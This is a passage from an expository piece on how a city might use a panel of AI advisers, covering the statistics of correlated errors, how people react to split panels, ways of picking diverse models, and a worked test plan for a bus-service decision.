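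### A list of positions and reasons

For a contested question, the alternative to a merged text is a short record of each member's answer. The bus panel's might look like this:

| Member | Position | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget officer | Switch to vans | A half-empty bus costs nearly as much to run as a full one | Higher wages for van drivers than the file assumes |
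| Disabled passenger | Keep the buses | Some vans may not carry wheelchairs, and booking may require a smartphone | Room for a wheelchair in every van, and booking by telephone |
| Transport engineer | Combine the two | Buses on the main roads still fill up | A fall in ridership on the main roads too |

A summariser might turn this into a recommendation to introduce vans gradually while protecting accessibility. None of the members proposed that, though it sounds reasonable. It turns the passenger's condition for accepting any vans into a general aim, and the councillor can no longer see that the budget officer and the passenger want opposite things. With the list, she can ask the manufacturer whether every van takes a wheelchair, and she knows whose position depends on the answer.

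A list takes longer to read, and with twenty members it would be as hard to use as the original answers. Grouping members with the same position helps, as long as their different reasons and conditions stay separate. For a question with a correct answer, such as last year's cost per passenger, the councillor needs only the number, the vote and any specific reason to doubt the number. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) adds that, even for such questions, a minority's warning of a potentially serious risk should stay visible next to the agreed answer.

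### How often good panels disagree

Once the councillor can see the votes, she has to decide what a split means. Suppose five independent members each have a 90% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right 99.1% of the time. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, the chance that *K* members of accuracy *p* are not unanimous is

1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

which is 41% here. About four in five of these disagreements involve a lone dissenter. Sasahara and colleagues reserve the term "visible dissent" for votes with at least two members on each side, which happen only 8.1% of the time in this panel.

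| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is then right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59% | 99.998% |
| 4–1 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 3–2 | 8% | 90% |

Votes on opposite sides cancel, so only the size of the lead matters. If each member is right with probability *p* and the majority is ahead by *d* votes, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵈ. With *p* = 0.9, a lead of three gives odds of 729 to 1, and a lead of one gives 9 to 1, the same as a single member's answer. Rejecting a 4–1 verdict because the panel "couldn't agree" means ignoring very good advice. More caution is justified after a 3–2 vote, although the majority is still the best guess.

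Real members share errors, so the table is too optimistic. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 members that are each right 70% of the time. Independent members would all be wrong about once in twenty million questions, but strongly correlated members were all wrong about once in 66. Correlation also reduced the share of votes with at least two members on each side from 95% to 63%, so the panel looked more united even though its unanimous verdicts were less trustworthy.

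This is a problem for the common practice of sending only disputed answers to a person for checking. As *JuryProbe* (2026) points out, a panel looks most reliable when all its members make the same error, so checking only disputed answers will never catch that error. A city that can make ten checks should use some of them on unanimous answers. The councillor is unlikely to make this correction by instinct. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

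### How people respond to a split panel

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how 348 people in Japan used advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants made 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or would want a second date. They answered, read each adviser's prediction and explanation, then answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

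On two of the three tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

Unanimity made people much more willing to follow the panel, whether it was right or wrong. These are the results for the income task with three advisers, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

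| | Unanimous panel | One dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was wrong and switched to the right answer | 90% | 46% |
| Participant was right and kept the right answer | 21% | 60% |

A dissenter on the panel made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. Their final accuracy in these cases was 57% with a unanimous panel and 51% with a divided one, so the dissent did not make them better at judging when to follow the advice.

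With five advisers, people's accuracy improved after a 4–1 vote but not measurably after a 3–2 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the 3–2 result to confusion, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. But participants also had little to gain from a 3–2 majority, which would have been right 70% of the time if the advisers had been independent, because they were already right about 64% of the time on their own. The advisers had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared errors, and a 3–2 majority may have been right less often than that 70%.

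The experiment used short predictions with correct answers, so it is only a rough guide to how a councillor would read three reports on buses. Sasahara and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which people see the separate verdicts, the verdicts with the margin and an estimate of confidence, or one agreed answer with the full panel available to view. Researchers would compare how accurate people are, how well their trust matches the evidence, and how much effort they need.

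### Staged dissent

The opposite mistake is to treat disagreement created by the prompts as evidence that the question is open. A panel assigned opposing sides will disagree whatever the file contains, but the councillor may still conclude that informed opinion is divided.

A well-argued false case can mislead a reader who already has the right answer. In each of Rahman and colleagues' debates, a capable model argued for a false answer and had as much opportunity to speak as its opponent. Between 12 and 20% of participants who started with the right answer ended with the wrong one, depending on how confident they had been. Some of them might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. Debate still helped more people than it harmed.

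Nemeth's experiments with devil's advocates suggest that readers who know the dissent is staged may make a different mistake and ignore it. No experiment cited here compares readers who know that an AI panel's sides were assigned with readers who do not, so it is unclear which mistake the councillor is more likely to make.

The city can make both less likely by labelling the assigned positions and printing another result next to them. For example, it could also ask ten members without assigned sides, and nine might prefer the buses. If all ten are copies of one model, their agreement is only weak evidence that the buses are the better choice. But the councillor can see from it that the one-to-one split in the debate came from the prompts.

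## Choosing panel members and testing a panel

The names of roles and companies are a poor guide to how differently panel members will answer. A city would probably still choose by them, picking a budget officer, a passenger and an engineer, on models from three well-known companies. In Kohli's panel, the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies, and Upravitelev's pirate and postcolonial critic usually chose the same story. Some researchers therefore choose members by measured difference, but they don't all measure the same kind of difference.

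### Comparing how models put text together

Tieman and Markou use file compression to compare models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns that it has already met. If two texts share many patterns, they take up less space compressed together than apart. With *C*(*x*) for the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* for the two texts joined, their distance is

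(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Two identical answers would have a distance close to zero.

This distance also depends on the answers' lengths and on which characters they contain. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer's bytes, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions did not predict. They did this for 38 models, which answered each of 100 open-ended chat prompts 50 times. Two models get a high score if they arrange their text differently.

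The prompts had no right answers, so the method needs no answer key. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs with higher scores chose the same wrong answer less often, after adjustments for accuracy and for how similar their chat answers were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.216, so the score accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs.

The main score had this negative relationship on all ten benchmarks. A stricter version, which removes each model's general tendencies and keeps what is specific to the pair, had a stronger average correlation (−0.257), but the correlation was practically zero on a reasoning test called WorldSense. When the researchers used better measures of similarity in meaning, the main result weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 and no longer held on every benchmark.

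Tieman and Markou tested whether choosing panels by the score improves voting results. They ranked all 501,942 possible panels of five and compared the 200 most diverse with panels of similar accuracy. Under majority voting, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other panels, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. On Humanity's Last Exam alone, the diverse panels gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers because they more often failed to reach a majority. The gain is small for a method that required 5,000 answers from each model, but the same scores can be reused for many later panels.

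### Choosing models by their errors

A user with an answer key can measure errors directly. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu start from yes-or-no questions with known answers and a record of how each candidate model answered them. They then build a panel in steps:

1. Pick the model whose answers reveal the most about the right answers.
2. For every other model, calculate how much its answers would add for someone who already has the chosen models' answers.
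3. Add the model that contributes most, and repeat until the panel is full.

Each step uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A model that always repeats an existing member adds zero bits, however accurate it is. If all errors were independent, the procedure would pick the most accurate models.

Turkmen and colleagues describe the overlap between errors with a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool that separates how often each model errs from how much the errors coincide. On each question, model *j* has a hidden score

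*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

and errs if the score falls below a threshold set by its accuracy. All models share *U*, which works like the easiness of the question, while ξⱼ belongs to one model. Both follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which differs from the correlation between errors themselves.

Adding models averages out the ξⱼ but leaves *U*. If *U* is so low that every model is more likely wrong than right, even an endless panel will fail. For models of equal accuracy α, this happens with probability

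Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.55, the average in the study's medical test, no panel could get its error rate below about 13%. The copula reproduced the observed pattern of joint failures among 12 models well. In a much larger pool, Chen found that a model fitted to pairwise correlations underestimated how often everyone fails, so the real floor may be higher.

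On the medical questions, five models chosen by this procedure had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs. Combining the five most accurate models was thus no better than using GPT-5-chat alone, while the panel chosen by this procedure was better by about half a percentage point.

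Turkmen and colleagues also tried a common rule that rewards accuracy and penalises any resemblance to existing members. After choosing GPT-5-chat, which was 83.1% accurate, the rule added two models that were only about 66% accurate. Good models necessarily give the same answers to questions they all get right, so a rule that penalises all resemblance favours weak models.

A weak member can add difference merely by being wrong. Suppose two members are each right with probability *p*, a third is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, their majority is right with probability

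*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

which exceeds *p* only if *q* is above one half. With *p* = 0.9, a third member that flips a coin leaves the panel at 90%, no better than one good member alone, although its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. A third member that is right 40% of the time lowers the figure to 88.2%. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the accuracy of mixed teams followed the strength of their members, from 75.6% for three weak models to 93.7% for three strong ones, and spanning more model families brought no further benefit.

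### Choosing personas by a determinant

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also tested a way of choosing frames. The researchers wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. They gave each model a sentence naming each persona and recorded the model's internal activity as a list of numbers. Each list can be treated as a direction in space. The similarity *s* of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

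A team's score is the determinant of the table of similarities between its members. For two personas with similarity *s*, this is 1 − *s*², so a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. For three, it is the squared volume of the box spanned by the personas' directions, which is zero if the directions lie in one plane. The researchers calculated this score for all 19,600 trios on each of 23 models, then had trios debate at eleven levels of diversity.

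The most similar trios scored lower than debate without personas, by 4.3 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, 4.2 on general knowledge and 7.3 on common sense. The most diverse trios lost less but still did worse than copies without personas. The determinant measured how much the persona prompts differed, but members with more diverse prompts did not disagree more in their first answers.

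These were mostly small models, and stronger ones lost less. A budget officer is also a less distracting role than a Zen master. The experiment is weak evidence against using ordinary frames on current models, but good evidence that the distance between prompts can't be used to measure the distance between answers. Choosing models with dissimilar internal representations also does little to make their errors independent, according to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026).

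| Method | What it compares | Answer key needed to choose members |
|---|---|---|
| Tieman and Markou | How models arrange their text | No |
| Turkmen and colleagues | Errors | Yes |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | Descriptions of personas | No |

None of the three measures the positions members take. If the city wants members that disagree about the buses, it has to run each candidate on the bus question several times and record what it chooses. A frame that produces the same unusual position every time adds more to the panel than one whose position changes from run to run, though a caricature can also be consistent.

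Members can differ in approach as well as in wording and position. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared sets of solutions to mathematics problems, each with the same number of samples, and found that sets covering more approaches did better on all three models tested. In a related experiment, seeking several approaches helped mainly where the model could carry out each one. Telling a panel member to build a cost model from scratch, for example, is useful only if it can do so.

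### Finding errors that two models share

Choosing panel members more carefully makes shared errors rarer, but it doesn't show which answers contain them. Gorbett and colleagues tested two ways to find these errors.

One test is a contradiction check, which needs no answer key. The city could write two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "Ridership will fall by at least 20%" and "Ridership will not fall by at least 20%", and have two models judge each claim separately. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody yet knows which claim is false. If both models accept both claims, they share an error.

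The check gives only a minimum for shared errors. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, so the check catches the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent but wrong and the check misses them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the check caught 30 to 78% of the errors that models shared in their text answers, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. If every member of the bus panel trusts the forecast, they will all accept the claim of a large fall and reject its opposite, and the check will find nothing.

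The other way is to use a detector that ranks the claims two models both accept by how likely they are to be false. It needs labelled examples and access to the models' internal activity, which users of commercial models don't normally have. Given one shared error and one correct agreement from familiar material, the detector ranked the error as more likely to be false about 82% of the time. This fell to about 65% on new kinds of material, and with some pairs of models the detector did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

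Reading one model's activity worked as well as reading both, and a classifier trained only to separate true claims from false ones did better, at 90%. So shared errors seem to have no special signature, and the best way to find them is to use a more accurate checker.

### Different documents instead of different tones

A panel member can contribute a new fact if it is given different material from the others, but telling it to sound like an engineer doesn't change the file it works from.

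The new fact may be useless until someone combines it with other facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example with three coins, in which each member sees one coin and the panel must determine whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing only two of the coins doesn't help, so the panel needs all three. Dividing the evidence can therefore make discussion essential, but the panel fails if one member doesn't report its coin, as in the evacuation tasks.

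The most direct test of dividing documents among members had a better outcome. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked copies of one model, all with the same prompt, to forecast yes-or-no events. Every member received the most relevant half of the documents for the question, and the software divided the rest so that each member also had some that the others didn't. Members then exchanged arguments but not probabilities. They had to cite a document for every claim, and any document a member cited became available to the whole panel.

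The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. On this measure, the method beat the strongest alternative by 13% on 250 prediction-market questions and by 18% on 231 others. Part of the lead may come from a final step that pulls forecasts towards 30%, because the researchers had adjusted that step on the first set of questions. Results became much worse when every member received every document, which is better evidence for the method.

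Li and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple formula. If a share *r* of a member's error comes from the shared documents and the rest from its own, and both sources are equally noisy, two members' errors have a correlation of

*r*²/(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²)

This is 0.16 for *r* = 0.3, 0.5 for *r* = 0.5 and 0.84 for *r* = 0.7. Yet forecasts were about equally good whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents were shared. The researchers think this is because cited documents soon reach everyone. If so, it matters mainly that someone reads each document before hearing what the others think.

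The design also explains why these members did well where others failed. They all started with the most relevant material, and citing a document passed on its full text instead of one member's summary. If the city's file is short, giving every member all of it is still safer. If the file is long, each member could get the proposal, the forecast and the cost summary, plus either the passenger survey, the maintenance records or reports from cities that have tried vans. The software should pass on every cited page in full.

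Tests of giving members different tools are less direct. *TUMIX* (2025) compared groups that produced the same number of answers per round. Fifteen members with different ways of using search and code did better than three members that each answered five times, and those three did better than one member that answered fifteen times. But groups in which every member had both search and code did better than groups that lacked one of them. The city should therefore vary how members use their tools instead of taking tools away.

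Members can also work from different readings of the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model wrote three interpretations of a yes-or-no question, answered each and took the majority answer. This was often more accurate than a vote among three different models. "Should the city replace its buses?" could mean replacing all of them next year or only those on the emptiest routes, and it is easy to mistake different readings for disagreement.

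Assigning members different areas to search has the weakest support. No study cited here does this while keeping everything else the same, though *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) comes close by giving each retrieved document to its own member before a debate. The city could copy the design of *TeamGym* (2026), which compares one model that has all the facts, a team whose members each have some of them, and a team whose members get the source documents containing those facts. A drop from the single model to the team with separate facts shows how much performance is lost in communication, and a further drop for the team with documents shows how much is lost in finding the facts.

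### A test plan for one panel

Suppose the city's panel assigns the budget officer's frame to model A, the disabled passenger's to model B and the engineer's to model C. The members debate for two rounds, and a summariser writes a two-page report. Five comparisons would show which parts of this arrangement are useful.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The best single model, without a frame and with the same budget | The value of the whole panel beyond its extra computation |
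| One frame given to all three members | The effect of having different frames |
| The same frames, swapped between the models | Whether a contribution comes from the frame or the model |
| A solo control | The effect of reading one another |
| Questions with known answers | How accurate each member is, and which errors it shares |

Each comparison should change only one thing. The three members that share a frame should still run on models A, B and C, and every version should use the same summariser and page limit. The city can use the swapped runs to separate the effects of frame and model, provided it repeats each combination.

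A test that gives a panel and a single model "the same budget" should define the budget, such as total tokens or total cost, before anyone sees the results. The two budgets need not match exactly, but under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a panel's win counts only if the single model used at least as much as the panel. The single model should use its budget to generate several independent answers and merge them in one call.

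Comparing a panel with a single frame run the same number of times is a demanding test, because extra runs help even when the prompts are identical. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), twelve prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof did better than the best single prompt run twelve times. This was despite the repeated prompt having an advantage, since the researchers chose its voting threshold after seeing the results. Putting all twelve instructions into one prompt helped little, so the separate runs mattered too.

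The city could write a hundred yes-or-no questions with known answers from its own file, such as whether a route lost passengers last year. A few should contain a false premise. The city should also count empty and cut-off answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate seemed to score 1.8 points lower than voting until the researchers found that long transcripts had left some models no room to reply. When they reran those cases with more room, the gap almost disappeared.

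### How the results could change the panel

Imagine that two transport planners count the sound, distinct points in each report without knowing which version produced it. The city runs every version ten times and gets these averages:

| Version | Sound points |
|---|---|
| Full panel | 14 |
| Model A without a frame, same budget | 11 |
| One frame for all three members (the best of the three frames) | 10 |
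| Frames swapped between models | 14 |
| Solo control | 15 |

If each average has a standard error of 0.5, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.7. The panel's leads over a single frame and over model A, the latter by three points, are then convincing. The solo control's lead of one point over the panel could be chance, but there is no sign that panel members benefit from reading one another's answers. The city can also merge the first answers it already has. If the merged reports also contain 14 points, it can drop both debate rounds.

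The total stays at 14 when the planners assign the frames to different models, but they can also trace individual points to a frame or a model. Suppose the need for telephone booking comes up whenever a member has the passenger's frame, whichever model runs it, and the objection that the cost model leaves out the drivers' wages comes only from model B, whatever its frame. The city then has a reason to keep both the passenger's frame and model B.

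On the hundred questions with known answers, model A is wrong on 9, B on 11 and C on 28. B and C each correct four of A's mistakes, but B is wrong on only 6 of the questions that A gets right, while C is wrong on 23. B is therefore right in 4 of its 10 disagreements with A, so its objections are worth checking, while C is right in only 4 of 27.

The city could therefore drop model C and the debate, and run each of the three frames once on A and once on B. That takes seven calls, including the summary, instead of ten, and no member has to reread the others' messages. If model A alone had also found 14 points, the city could have dropped the panel altogether.

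The new panel needs a fresh test because the city chose it for doing well on these questions. Tieman and Markou avoided a similar problem by matching panels for accuracy on half of the benchmark questions and scoring them on the other half. The city could do the same with its hundred questions and repeat the count of sound points on another transport proposal.

### From answer keys to contested questions

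A good score on questions about the file shows that a member can read a cost table, but not how it will weigh cost against access. Models can make different mistakes and still have the same priorities, as the nearly identical value profiles reported by Huang and colleagues suggest. If the city chooses models for their different errors, it may therefore end up with several members that have the same priorities. It could also wrongly exclude a member that shares many factual errors with another but is the only one that gives much weight to a passenger's objection.

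The city should therefore use the known answers to exclude members that misread the file, not to rank the ones that remain. To choose among those, it could use an old transport proposal that drew written objections from residents. The panel would read the proposal without the objections, and the planners would count how many of the residents' concerns each member raised. This works only if the objections were never published, because otherwise the models may have been trained on them. The objections also leave out the concerns of residents who did not write in, so the planners should interview a few passengers and add their concerns.
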